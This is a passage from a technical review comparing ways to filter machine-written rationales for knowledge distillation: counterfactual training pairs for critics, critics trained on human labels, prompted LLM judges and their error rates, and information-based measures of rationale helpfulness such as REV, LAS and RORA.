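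| Attribute | Improved vs worsened | Improved vs original | Original vs worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | 99.3 | 98.3 | 70.9 |
| Answerability | 99.6 | 98.3 | 69.4 |
| Avoiding diagnostic bias | 99.8 | 86.9 | 94.5 |
| Clarity | 85.8 | 73.4 | 70.3 |
| Focus | 92.0 | 72.8 | 75.3 |
| Diagnostic relevance | 99.2 | 73.0 | 91.2 |
| All six | 96.0 | 83.8 | 78.6 |

The last column is the most relevant to a critic, because it compares an ordinary text with a deliberately damaged one. About a fifth of these pairs failed the check. For medical accuracy, the attribute closest to consistency, 29% failed. Some of those failures may be GPT-4o's own mistakes, and questions may be hard to make inaccurate because they assert so little. The rate for truncated conversations could be quite different. Still, the table shows that a model asked for a bad example doesn't always produce one.

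Filtering removed 13.9% of the pairs overall and seems to have helped slightly. Li and colleagues trained two small Llama models on the pairs and had them question a simulated patient before a diagnosis. With filtering, diagnostic accuracy rose from 85.4% to 87.8% for the smaller model and from 86.1% to 88.1% for the larger. The test had only 302 cases, so these gains are seven and six cases, which chance could explain.

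They also tried pairs in which one question was better or worse overall. These were easier to verify, with 95.7% of the original-versus-worsened pairs passing the check, but they led to lower diagnostic accuracy (83.8% for the smaller model and 85.8% for the larger). This suggests that texts that differ in many ways are easy to rank but reveal less about why one is better. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the six attributes together supplied about 69,000 training pairs and the overall judgement only 13,000. The models trained on overall judgements also did just as well when experts compared the questions directly.

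*FormalRx* (2026) applies the same approach to finding errors in translations of mathematical statements into code that a computer can check. Claude Sonnet 4 inserted errors from a fixed list of types into 17,000 correct translations, producing 70,000 candidates. About 56,000 compiled, meaning the computer accepted them as valid code. A second model then checked each error and its label, which left 52,521. Working from a list makes rare kinds of error less likely to be missing. A similar list for conversations might include attributing a remark to the wrong speaker, changing a number or inventing a motive.

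### Pairs checked by another model

Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, train small LLM judges for a task much like the critic's. A judge reads one response and decides whether it meets a criterion, such as making only claims that the given context supports. The researchers argue that ordinary labelled examples are poor at showing what separates responses that meet the criterion from those that don't, because responses to different questions differ in too many ways at once.

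The method starts with a question, a response a, and a label y, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a new response ã to the same question, which should have the opposite label, 1 − y. DeepSeek-R1, as auditor, then picks which of the two responses meets the criterion. It judges the pair twice, once in each order, to guard against a preference for one position. The pair is acceptable only if both verdicts match the original label. If not, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes another response, up to a fixed number of attempts.

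The sizes of the training sets imply that between 85% and 99% of the original examples got an acceptable pair, depending on the criterion. The auditor is independent of the small judge, but it comes from the same company as the model that writes the responses, so the two may miss some of the same errors.

The small judge, Qwen3-8B, trains on two tasks together: deciding whether a single response meets the criterion, and picking which of two responses does. In use, it only ever judges single responses. Training on pairs could therefore be a distraction, and Zangooei and colleagues set out two conditions under which it should help:

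∇L_pair(θ*_point) ≈ 0

uᵀ H_pair u ≫ 0

Here L_pair is the loss on the pairs, θ*_point is the parameter setting that works best for single responses, and ∇ is the slope. If the slope of the pair loss is close to zero at θ*_point, training on pairs won't move the judge away from that setting. H_pair is the curvature of the pair loss, and u is any direction of change in the parameters that affects how the judge applies the criterion. High curvature along u means even a small change in that direction makes the judge much worse at the pairs. The pairs therefore help determine the parameters that matter for the criterion.

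Pairs built from the original examples should meet the slope condition, because a judge that is right about each response separately will also pick the right one from the pair. If the two responses in each pair differ only in whether they meet the criterion, the pairs should also meet the curvature condition. Zangooei and colleagues present this as a conjecture and test its predictions without measuring the slope or curvature directly.

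The theory also predicts that training on both tasks together will work better than an earlier method, which trains a separate model on each task and averages their parameters. Consider a single parameter whose best value is 0 for single responses and 1 for pairs. With equal amounts of each kind of data, joint training gives approximately

θ = (h_point × 0 + h_pair × 1) / (h_point + h_pair)

where h_point and h_pair are the curvatures of the two losses. If these are 9 and 1, the result is 0.1, close to the best value for single responses. If they are 1 and 9, it is 0.9. Simple averaging gives 0.5 in both cases, so it ignores which task provides more information about that parameter.

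The table shows macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to acceptable and unacceptable responses. The last column is for the criterion closest to consistency, which is whether a response makes claims that its context doesn't support.

| Training of the small judge | Average over six criteria | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 88.7 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 | 90.8 |
| Separate models, averaged | 86.6 | 90.9 |
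| Single responses only | 87.9 | 94.9 |
| Single responses and pairs together | 90.4 | 99.6 |

Pairs alone barely helped, probably because they show which of two responses is better but not whether either is good enough. Adding pairs to the single responses raised the average score by 2.5 points. Scores improved on all six criteria, though the gain on the harmful content criterion was no larger than the normal variation between runs.

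The 2.5-point gain is uncertain for several reasons. Zangooei and colleagues trained only one judge for each condition and used it in every repeated run, so another training run might have given a different gap. Joint training also used nearly twice as many examples. The study did not compare it with training on the same number of ordinary examples or on unaudited pairs, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the counterfactuals themselves. For the factual correctness criterion, the same question could also appear in both the training and test sets with different answers, so a counterfactual answer written for training might closely resemble the test answer.

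### Teaching a critic what to ignore

A critic also needs to learn which differences don't matter. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges by adding irrelevant features that tend to sway them. This turned 35% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts and 10% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's into wrong ones. The paper proposes training judges on examples in which those features vary in a controlled way. This requires knowing in advance which features mislead judges.

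Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, found a way around this. They were training reward models, which give each answer to a question a score. A language model identified the qualities that mattered for each question, such as accuracy, and rewrote answers to be better or worse in one of them. The researchers then took pairs of answers and attached them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the reward model should score them equally, however much they differ in length or style. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for such a pair is

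−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

This loss is smallest when the scores are equal. It is 0.69 when Δ is 0 and 1.13 when Δ is 2, so it penalizes the model for scoring either answer higher than the other.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can choose the better of two answers, the full method raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B from 81.2% to 87.8%, and of one built on Qwen2.5-7B from 78.2% to 83.2%. Srivastava and colleagues also tried several other kinds of tied pair, and every version did better than training on the rewritten answers without ties.

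DOCTOR's critic could benefit from a similar change. Researchers could pair each hand-picked rationale with a second conversation and label the pair inconsistent. The same broad, well-written rationale would then appear as both a good and a bad example, so the critic would have to use the conversation to tell which was which. The second conversation would ideally be the original with one important fact changed, much like the edited premises that Kaushik and colleagues used. If it were a random conversation, the change of topic would give the answer away.

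### What makes a good counterfactual

Wang and colleagues' survey defines a counterfactual as the smallest change to a text that leads a model to classify it differently. For a text x, a classifier f and a desired new label y′, the aim is to find the text c that solves

minimise dist(x, c), subject to f(c) = y′

where dist measures how much the text has changed. This definition suits researchers who want to explain a classifier's decisions. For training a critic, though, the true label has to change, whatever any existing classifier makes of the text. That is why a valid label needs a separate check, by a person or by a model that didn't write the example.

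It is less clear that the two examples in a pair should differ as little as possible. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) found that looser, machine-written rewrites of film reviews worked better than human edits in most tests on other kinds of text. The pairs that improved Zangooei and colleagues' judges were not always minimal either. In their published example, someone asks how to pickpocket a stranger. One response gives instructions that read like the rules of a video game, and the other is a longer refusal that offers safety advice. The responses also differ in tone and content, and the auditor checked only which one met the criterion.

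Small edits can even cause problems if they all follow the same pattern. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) shows mathematically how this can happen when several features determine the label but the edits change only some of them. For instance, if workers always reversed a review's sentiment by swapping adjectives, a classifier might learn about adjectives and neglect sarcasm. DOCTOR makes all its bad examples by deleting earlier turns, so they probably include few rationales that follow the whole conversation correctly but get one number wrong, like the explanation with the 64-volume manga series in Ye and Durrett's study.

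Bad examples should also resemble the errors the critic will see in use. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) measured this resemblance for multiplication problems by collecting errors that three models had made naturally and checking how many also appeared among artificial errors. Between 95% and 99% did, but training on the artificial errors still did not teach the models to correct themselves, so a close resemblance may not be enough.

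It is doubtful that the bad examples used to train DOCTOR's critic resemble the errors it has to catch. Those examples come from a teacher that saw only one turn of the conversation and had to guess the rest. The teacher saw the whole conversation when it wrote the rationales that the critic screens, so errors in those rationales are more likely to come from misreading the conversation or reading too much into it. The critic also trained only on machine-written conversations from SODA, while three of the four collections it later screened are human-made.

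## How do critics trained on human labels or prompted as judges compare?

The surest way to get bad examples that resemble a teacher's real errors is to have people mark what is wrong in its ordinary output. Researchers did this two years before DOCTOR. More recently, several teams have used neither human labels nor a trained critic, and instead ask a large language model whether each rationale is sound.

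### Ten thousand human judgements

In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write short statements of everyday knowledge in the format of ATOMIC, the collection that later supplied DOCTOR's question types. Each statement links an event to an inference, for example that someone who starts running gets in shape. The statements are much shorter than rationales, but screening them is a similar problem because the inference has to fit the event, as a rationale has to fit its conversation.

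GPT-3 produced 6.5 million different statements. Paid workers accepted 78.5% of a sample, compared with 86.8% for human-written statements from ATOMIC. To close the gap, West and colleagues collected one judgement on each of 10,000 randomly chosen statements and used 8,000 of them to train a critic. The critic was a version of RoBERTa-large, the same model that Chae and colleagues later used for DOCTOR. They describe GPT-3 and the critic together as a new teacher:

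P_critical(x) ∝ P_GPT-3(x | p) · A(x)

Here x is a statement, p is the prompt, and A(x) is the critic's verdict, 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. The new teacher's probability for a statement is proportional to GPT-3's probability if the critic accepts the statement, and zero if it doesn't. Suppose GPT-3 would write one of three statements with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the critic rejects the first. The other two probabilities keep their ratio but must add up to 1, so they become 0.6 and 0.4. In practice nobody calculates this, because deleting the rejected statements from GPT-3's output has the same effect.

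The critic gives each statement a score, so the researchers could choose how strict to be. The last two columns of this table follow from the first two:

| Statements kept | Share that workers accepted | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million (all) | 78.5% | 5.1 million | 1.4 million |
| 5.1 million | 88.4% | 4.5 million | 0.6 million |
| 4.4 million | 91.5% | 4.0 million | 0.4 million |
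| 3.0 million | 95.3% | 2.9 million | 0.1 million |
| 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.4 million | 0.1 million |

Dropping the worst-scoring fifth of the statements removed more than half of the unacceptable ones, but about four in ten of the statements dropped were acceptable. The strictest setting, which kept 38% of the statements, removed nearly all the unacceptable ones and more than half of the acceptable ones. West and colleagues could afford to discard so many because each statement cost about a tenth of a cent. A developer with a few thousand rationales and no cheap way to get more might prefer a lenient setting.

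They also tested whether the critic compares the event with the inference. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a critic ranks good statements above bad ones. Random order scores 79.3 because most of the statements are good. A critic given only the inference scored 81.9, and one given only the event scored 86.2. Adding separate scores for the event and the inference gave 87.1, while the full critic, given both together, scored 94.0.

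The gain from 87.1 to 94.0 must come from relating the event to the inference. For example, one rejected statement was that X can't find his shirt and, as a result, is wearing a shirt, which is wrong only because of how the two halves combine. The remaining advantage over random order, slightly more than half of the critic's total, came from text that is odd by itself, such as someone having a fire in the bath.

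West and colleagues tested whether a strict filter keeps only safe, repetitive statements by removing near-duplicates until the remaining inferences for each event were all reasonably different. This left 68% of the full collection and 80% of the most strictly filtered one, so filtering seemed to increase variety. Part of that increase is probably automatic, because an event with fewer inferences has fewer chances of a near-duplicate. The number of distinct statements fell from 4.4 million to 2.0 million.

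The student was GPT-2 XL, about a hundredth the size of GPT-3. Workers judged its inferences for 1,000 new inputs:

| Model | Inferences that workers accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (the teacher) | 73.3% |
| Student trained on all 6.5 million statements | 78.4% |
| Student trained on human-written ATOMIC | 81.5% |
| Student trained on 4.4 million filtered statements | 82.9% |
| Student trained on 2.5 million filtered statements | 87.5% |

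Filtering removed more than 60% of the student's training data, yet the student improved by nine points and moved from below the student trained on human writing to above it. However, paid workers applied the same standard of acceptability when they labelled the critic's training data and when they graded the student, so anything they tend to overlook would be missing from both the labels and the grades.

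### What people accept

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, applied the same idea to explanations, which are closer to rationales. They gave GPT-3 questions from CommonsenseQA and SNLI together with the correct answers, and had it explain the answers. The task in SNLI is to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Three workers judged each explanation, and it counted as acceptable only if all three agreed.

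When GPT-3 wrote one explanation per question, choosing the most likely token at each step, 46.3% of its explanations for CommonsenseQA and 31.5% for SNLI met that standard. The researchers then sampled four more per question, with some randomness, and only 25.1% and 11.3% of these were acceptable. But at least one of the five explanations was acceptable for 79.5% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 51.2% of the SNLI ones, so a good enough critic could greatly improve the results by choosing among them.

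Wiegreffe and colleagues collected judgements on about 6,200 explanations per dataset and used most of them to train T0-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows its average precision on the test questions, and how often the top-ranked explanation of the five was acceptable:

| Ranked by | CommonsenseQA, precision | CommonsenseQA, top choice | SNLI, precision | SNLI, top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
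| Random order | 31.6 | 30.6% | 14.4 | 14.7% |
| GPT-3's own probability | 45.6 | 52.0% | 32.7 | 32.0% |
| Critic that sees only the explanation | 54.1 | 47.3% | 30.6 | 30.9% |
| Full critic | 64.0 | 59.9% | 47.6 | 38.7% |

The full critic did best throughout, though its choices fell well short of the best available. Its precision of 64.0 is not directly comparable with the 94.0 in the previous study, because acceptable explanations were much rarer here. The critic that never saw the question did surprisingly well on CommonsenseQA, which suggests that people judge an explanation partly by how it is written.

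The workers often disagreed with each other, with agreement of only 0.34 for CommonsenseQA and 0.39 for SNLI, where 1 would be perfect. Even so, training on one randomly chosen judgement per explanation, instead of the combined verdict of three, lowered average precision only from 64.0 to 59.8 on CommonsenseQA and made no clear difference on SNLI. About 5,000 yes-or-no judgements were therefore enough to train a useful critic. The critic did about as well when a new group of workers labelled the SNLI test, so it had not just learned the first group's quirks.

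A more serious problem is that the workers' verdicts correlated more strongly with whether an explanation was grammatical (0.31) than with whether it was factual (0.17) or added any information (0.05). When the critic scored a sampled explanation above GPT-3's default one, the sampled explanation tended to be more informative and to support the answer better, but on CommonsenseQA it also tended to be less factual.

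In one SNLI example, the premise describes an officer standing to the left of a large structure. The critic chose an explanation about "an officer in a structure standing to one side", and all three workers had accepted it. That explanation misstates the premise, so it is inconsistent in the sense used here. If the training labels contain many such oversights, the critic will learn to make them.

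### Asking a language model instead

Both of those studies used GPT-3 in 2021, when no general-purpose model could judge explanations well enough to replace a trained critic. A prompted judge needs only instructions. *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (Lei, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses such a judge as the second of two filters in a method called QR-Distill. Gemini 1.5 Pro solves each question in several styles, such as working backwards or writing pseudocode. The first filter discards solutions that end in a wrong answer. In the second, a separate language model checks the rest for invented or spurious steps, and only the solutions it marks as logically valid go on to the students.

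Without the two filters, average accuracy on three datasets fell from about 70% to 66% for a student based on Mistral-7B, and from 70% to 56% for one based on Gemma-7B. But Lei and colleagues removed both filters at once, so we can't tell how much the judge added to the answer check, if anything. They also don't name the judge or report how often it was wrong.

Li, Peng and Decker (2026) cite DOCTOR's filters as a precedent in *TELLER*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to work out what a table cell refers to. In one table, for instance, "Emmanuel Cooper" could mean a potter and writer or a book. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.2 wrote 36,276 rationales for this task. The researchers removed any that had a wrong answer or an invalid format, contained unsupported claims, were repetitive or leaked the answer. They also cut copied lists and repetition from the longest rationales.

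These checks removed only 635 rationales, or 1.8%, compared with 25% for DOCTOR. The teachers are far better than ChatGPT was in 2023, but the filter may also have been more lenient. Li and colleagues do not explain how they detected claims that the table doesn't support. This is the difficult part, because a short program can find repetition or a wrong answer but not an unsupported claim.

The student scored lower after training on the filtered rationales than after training on bare answers: 92.9% versus 94.4% on one test set, and 79.1% versus 87.6% on another. Unfinished output may explain part of the second gap, since 13% of the student's responses on that test set lacked a complete rationale.

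*The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 rationales with those of human experts and found close agreement, with a score of 0.84. However, the paper lists a different and much older model, Llama 2 70B, as the judge that filtered the rationales for text questions. Students trained on the rationales that judge kept averaged 41.0% on seven datasets, no better than the 41.8% for unfiltered rationales. Filtering with an answer check alone gave 44.7%. One judge's high agreement with people is little evidence that another judge is reliable, even if both follow the same instructions.

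*DKL* (2026) provides a rare direct measurement of a prompted filter, although it tested question-and-answer pairs, not rationales. Llama 3.1 70B rated each pair out of 10, and the researchers kept only those that scored 10. Even with this cut-off, the strictest possible, the filter removed only about 71% of the pairs that people had called ill-formed. It shrank the two datasets by 26% and 32%.

### How often prompted judges miss a bad step

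The best measurements come from mathematics, where experts can mark each step of a solution as right or wrong. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a solution, or report that there is none. The score, out of 100, is high only if the judge does well on both flawed and error-free solutions. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists scores of 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Smaller models trained to score steps ranged from 26.6 to 73.5.

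The easier half of that benchmark is now nearly solved. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge and first tested it on 200 of these solutions, giving it the correct solution for comparison. The judge found the exact wrong step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and passed 97 of 100 clean ones, for a score of about 91. o1-mini had scored roughly the same on the same kinds of problem without the correct solution. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the labels, a possibility the benchmark's creators acknowledge.

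The gaps are much larger on harder problems. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label 1,860 steps from solutions to recent olympiad problems, then tested 29 judges on them. GPT-5 averaged 87% accuracy across correct and incorrect steps. Weaker judges approved almost every step. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it passed about 98% of the correct steps but caught only 14% of the wrong ones. Filtering with such a judge would leave a set of rationales almost unchanged, but the developer would think a capable model had checked them.

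Newer models are still too generous with hard material. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested judges on 888 proofs at university level that experts had annotated in full:

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
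| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 rejected almost three-quarters of the flawed proofs, but in about a quarter of those rejections its reasons did not match the experts'. These figures overstate the error rate for everyday rationales, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs that another model had judged inconsistently.

Judges can also be far too strict. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) used counterfactual steps to test judges instead of training them. A language model altered 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step, replacing one step in each with a plausible version that does not follow from the earlier steps. When o4-mini read the whole solution, it reported an error in 94% of the altered solutions, but also in 40% of the flawless ones. GPT-4.1 flagged 55% of the flawless ones. In a set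 of 1,000 solutions of which 100 were flawed, a filter with o4-mini's error rates would remove 94 flawed solutions and about 360 good ones.

Detecting missing steps was another weakness. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution and asked for a rating of how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. Even with 70% of the steps deleted, the average score was around 3.

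The wording of the instructions may explain part of the difference between lenient and strict judges. Mittal and Arike asked for the position of the faulty step, which could encourage a judge to find one. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared three prompts on the same olympiad proofs. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27 points, mainly because it led the model to reject correct proofs. A developer can adjust a trained critic's cut-off, but the strictness of a judge that only answers yes or no can change when someone rewrites a sentence of its prompt.

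Naik and colleagues also read the cases in which smaller judges had approved flawed proofs. Sometimes the judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted it, and sometimes it supplied a missing argument and then passed the proof as complete. One of their remedies uses this second tendency by telling the judge to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. Collecting 12 verdicts from varied prompts and accepting a proof only if at least eight approved it raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B on one dataset from 75.5% to 85.2%.

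A judge's tendency to fill gaps could be especially harmful with conversations. ChatGPT's rationale for Viggo's mug relied on his love of coffee, which nobody had mentioned. A charitable judge can easily assume this, since people who own coffee mugs usually like coffee. *SAFE* (2026) similarly distinguishes mathematical steps, which can be correct without support from any particular text, from steps in answering questions about documents, which need such support. Error rates from mathematics are therefore only a rough guide to how well a judge would catch inconsistency with a conversation.

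### What each critic costs and misses

| | Counterfactual examples, as in DOCTOR | Human labels | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work | Picking 6,000 good rationales | Judging 5,000 to 10,000 outputs | Writing a prompt and labelling a test sample |
| Cost of each check | Low, with a small model | Low, with a small model | Higher, with a large model |
| Source of its standard | How the bad examples were made | What the raters noticed | The prompt and the judge's own ability |
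| Likely misses | Errors unlike the artificial ones | Fluent errors that raters overlook | Plausible steps and gaps it fills in itself |

Human labels were less expensive than people often assume, at least for simple material. West and colleagues paid $0.17 for a task that took about 30 seconds. If each task was one judgement, 10,000 judgements cost $1,700 and took about 83 hours. Picking DOCTOR's good rationales took no more time than that only if the rough estimate of 100 hours is too high, so the counterfactual method may not have saved any human time. It would save more for a developer who skipped the picking and trusted the teacher's ordinary rationales as good examples.

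Human labeling time rises steeply with difficulty. The labels in *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step, including three rounds of review. At that rate, 10,000 labels would take nearly 2,700 hours. Labels can also go out of date. A critic trained on GPT-3's awkward phrasing has been trained on few examples of the polished errors a 2026 model makes, whereas a developer can use a prompted judge on a new teacher the same day.

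Still, training on expert labels can work better than prompting when the material is hard. Kong and colleagues trained their own judge from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which had rejected only 38.7% of the flawed proofs before training. They used about 2,000 expert annotations and added 1,200 good examples by having models repair flawed proofs according to the experts' suggestions, roughly the reverse of DOCTOR's procedure. The trained judge evaluates each proof eight separate times and accepts it only if all eight evaluations are positive. It did substantially better than GPT-5.5 on proofs kept out of training. Some of that advantage may come from the repeated evaluations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the labels.

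A developer can also use a small critic to apply a large judge's standards with less compute. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Qwen3-1.7B and used them to filter training data for a 7-billion-parameter student. The student did about as well as one trained on data chosen by DeepSeek-V3, and both filters usually beat random selection. Such a critic is small enough to run on hundreds of thousands of rationales, but if its labels come from a large judge, it will tend to copy that judge's mistakes.

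None of these studies compares all three kinds of critic on the same rationales, so a developer has to measure the candidates on a sample of the teacher's own output. People, or at least a model unrelated to the judge, should label that sample. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a test as circular when one family of models supplies both the training signal and the final evaluation. The sample doesn't have to be large. A critic that catches 80 of 100 flawed rationales has a true catch rate of roughly 72% to 88%, which is enough to distinguish it from a judge like GPT-4.1 that approves nearly everything.

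## How can helpfulness be measured?

Helpfulness looks easier to measure than consistency, which takes a trained critic or a capable judge. The developer already has the correct output, and a language model can score the rationale without any labels. However, a rationale can make the output more probable without explaining it.

### DOCTOR's helpfulness ratio

For a conversation U followed by a real reply u, Chae and colleagues keep a rationale Z if

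P(u | Z, U) / P(u | U) > 0.95

The left-hand side is the helpfulness ratio. Cosmo, the 3-billion-parameter dialogue model, computes both probabilities. A ratio above 1 means that the rationale made the real reply more probable. The cut-off of 0.95 is lenient, because a rationale passes even if it makes no difference or makes the reply slightly less probable. Chae and colleagues don't explain why they chose this value.

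The formula also leaves open whether P is the probability of the whole reply or an average per token. They mention in an appendix that they calculate it from the reply's perplexity, which suggests an average. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a reply of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) log P(u))

One divided by the perplexity is therefore the typical probability of a single token (strictly, the geometric mean). The filter presumably uses this inverse so that good predictions, which have low perplexity, get high scores.

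The choice makes a large difference. Suppose that a reply has ten tokens, and that a rationale raises its log-probability from −30 to −27:

| | Without the rationale | With the rationale | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | e^(−30) | e^(−27) | e^3, or about 20 |
| Per token | e^(−3), or 0.050 | e^(−2.7), or 0.067 | e^0.3, or about 1.35 |

The same improvement is a factor of 20 by one measure and an increase of 35% by the other.

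The ratios that Chae and colleagues report, with a mean of 1.076 and a standard deviation of 0.496, fit the per-token reading. Ratios for whole replies would vary far more, because a change of 3 in log-probability gives a ratio of about 20 if it is a rise and 0.05 if it is a fall.

On this reading, the filter is even more lenient than it looks. A rationale that makes every token of a reply 5% less probable is still on the borderline, but it cuts the probability of a ten-token reply by about 40% (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60) and that of a 20-token reply by about 64%.

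Averaging also gives a good rationale less credit when the reply is longer. Suppose the only hard word in Tom's reply to Maya is "drive", and a rationale raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.5 while leaving the probabilities of the other words unchanged. The ratio is 5^(1/5), or 1.38, in a five-token reply, but only 1.08 in a 20-token reply. Using the probability of the whole reply would avoid this problem, but tiny changes in many tokens would add up, and long replies would tend to get very high or very low ratios.

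If the ratios followed a bell curve with this mean and standard deviation, about 40% of them would fall below 0.95, but the filter rejected only 11.1%. Most ratios must therefore be fairly close to 1, with a few very high ones increasing the standard deviation. Many rationales probably made little difference to Cosmo's prediction, and raising the cut-off from 0.95 to 1 might have removed many more.

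### From a ratio to information

The logarithm of the ratio is the information gain:

log P(u | Z, U) − log P(u | U)

The helpfulness score measures how much the rationale raises the log-probability that the model assigns to the reply. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and each bit means that the probability doubles. The rationale in the example above scores 4.3 bits for the whole reply, or 0.43 bits per token.

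This is only the information that a particular model can use. If ChatGPT wrote a perfect rationale in a language that Cosmo had never seen, the ratio would be about 1. The formal name for what a model can extract is usable information, or V-information, where V is the family of models allowed to do the predicting. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, give the most direct way to apply it to rationales:

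Q(R) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, R)

Here X is the input, Y is the correct output and R is the rationale. H_V is the average surprise, −log P, under the best predictor in the family. Q(R) is therefore the average information gain of a model trained to predict from both inputs and rationales over one trained to predict from inputs alone.

DOCTOR's filter is a rougher version of this, because Cosmo had no training on rationales in DOCTOR's question-and-answer format. A low ratio may sometimes mean only that Cosmo couldn't use text in that format.

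### Why repeating the answer scores best

The helpfulness ratio cannot exceed 1 / P(u | U), because no probability can exceed 1. A rationale reaches that limit by making the output certain, and the surest way to do that is to state the output. In Maya's conversation, the rationale "Tom is about to say that he will drive her" would score higher than any explanation about trains and flights.

Jiang and colleagues measured this effect on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human-written rationale is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people and people can ride horses. They compared such rationales with the bare sentence "The answer is True" or its opposite, which explains nothing. The plain information gain was 0.121 for the human-written rationales and 0.673 for the bare answer. The bare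 answer's score was close to log 2, or 0.693, the maximum for any rationale on a question the model can otherwise only guess.

Researchers have corrected for this in at least three ways, each of which changes a different part of the measurement.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, change how the scores are averaged. Their original purpose was to test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will output, right or wrong, but the method also works with correct answers. The observer, a small language model called T5-Base, makes three predictions: from the input, from the explanation, and from both. If it can get the output from the explanation alone, they class the explanation as leaking. The gain for each example is 1 if adding the explanation to the input turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise.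 The final score, called LAS, is

LAS = ½ (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the others)

Suppose 95 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 20 points, while the other five neither leak nor help. The average gain across all 100 is 19 points, but LAS is 10 because it gives the two groups equal weight.

That example is realistic. By this test, about 85% of the human explanations leaked in one dataset and about 97% in another, so half of the second dataset's score came from 3% of its explanations. If every explanation leaks, the score is undefined. Hase and colleagues don't treat leakage as a fault in itself, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. However, their adjustment applies only to a whole set of explanations, so it can't be used to decide whether to keep a particular one.

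Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, change the baseline. Instead of comparing a rationale with nothing, they compare it with an empty one that merely combines the question and the answer. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the empty rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." If b is the empty rationale and r the real one, the score for the answer y is

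REV = log P(y | r, b) − log P(y | b)

A separately trained model supplies each probability. An explanation that only repeats the answer should score zero, because b already contains the answer. The scores match the known quality of several datasets. Human rationales averaged 0.79 in ECQA, a collection of explanations for CommonsenseQA, and 0.24 in CoS-E, an older collection with well-known quality problems. They averaged 0.08 in a dataset where many explanations just follow a template such as "A implies B".

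The weakness of this approach is that the empty rationale may fully determine the answer, leaving a real rationale nothing to add. This is most likely with yes-or-no questions.

Jiang and colleagues change the model that does the predicting. Their method, RORA, has three stages:

1. A very simple model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. It is too weak to follow an argument, so the words it relies on are likely to be the ones that give the answer away.
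2. A second model rewrites only those words to suit each possible answer. "The answer is True" may become "The answer is False", but the correct answer attached to the example stays the same.
3. The scoring model trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that varies between them.

The score is then the ordinary information gain, calculated with a model that has learned to ignore giveaways. The counterfactual examples here have the opposite purpose to those used for DOCTOR's critic, since they teach a model which differences don't matter.

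The table compares the measures on StrategyQA. The third column of scores is for rationales that restate the question and answer as a sentence, such as "Chuck Norris could ride a horse."

| Measure | Facts | Facts and the answer | Restatement | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain information gain | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
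| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

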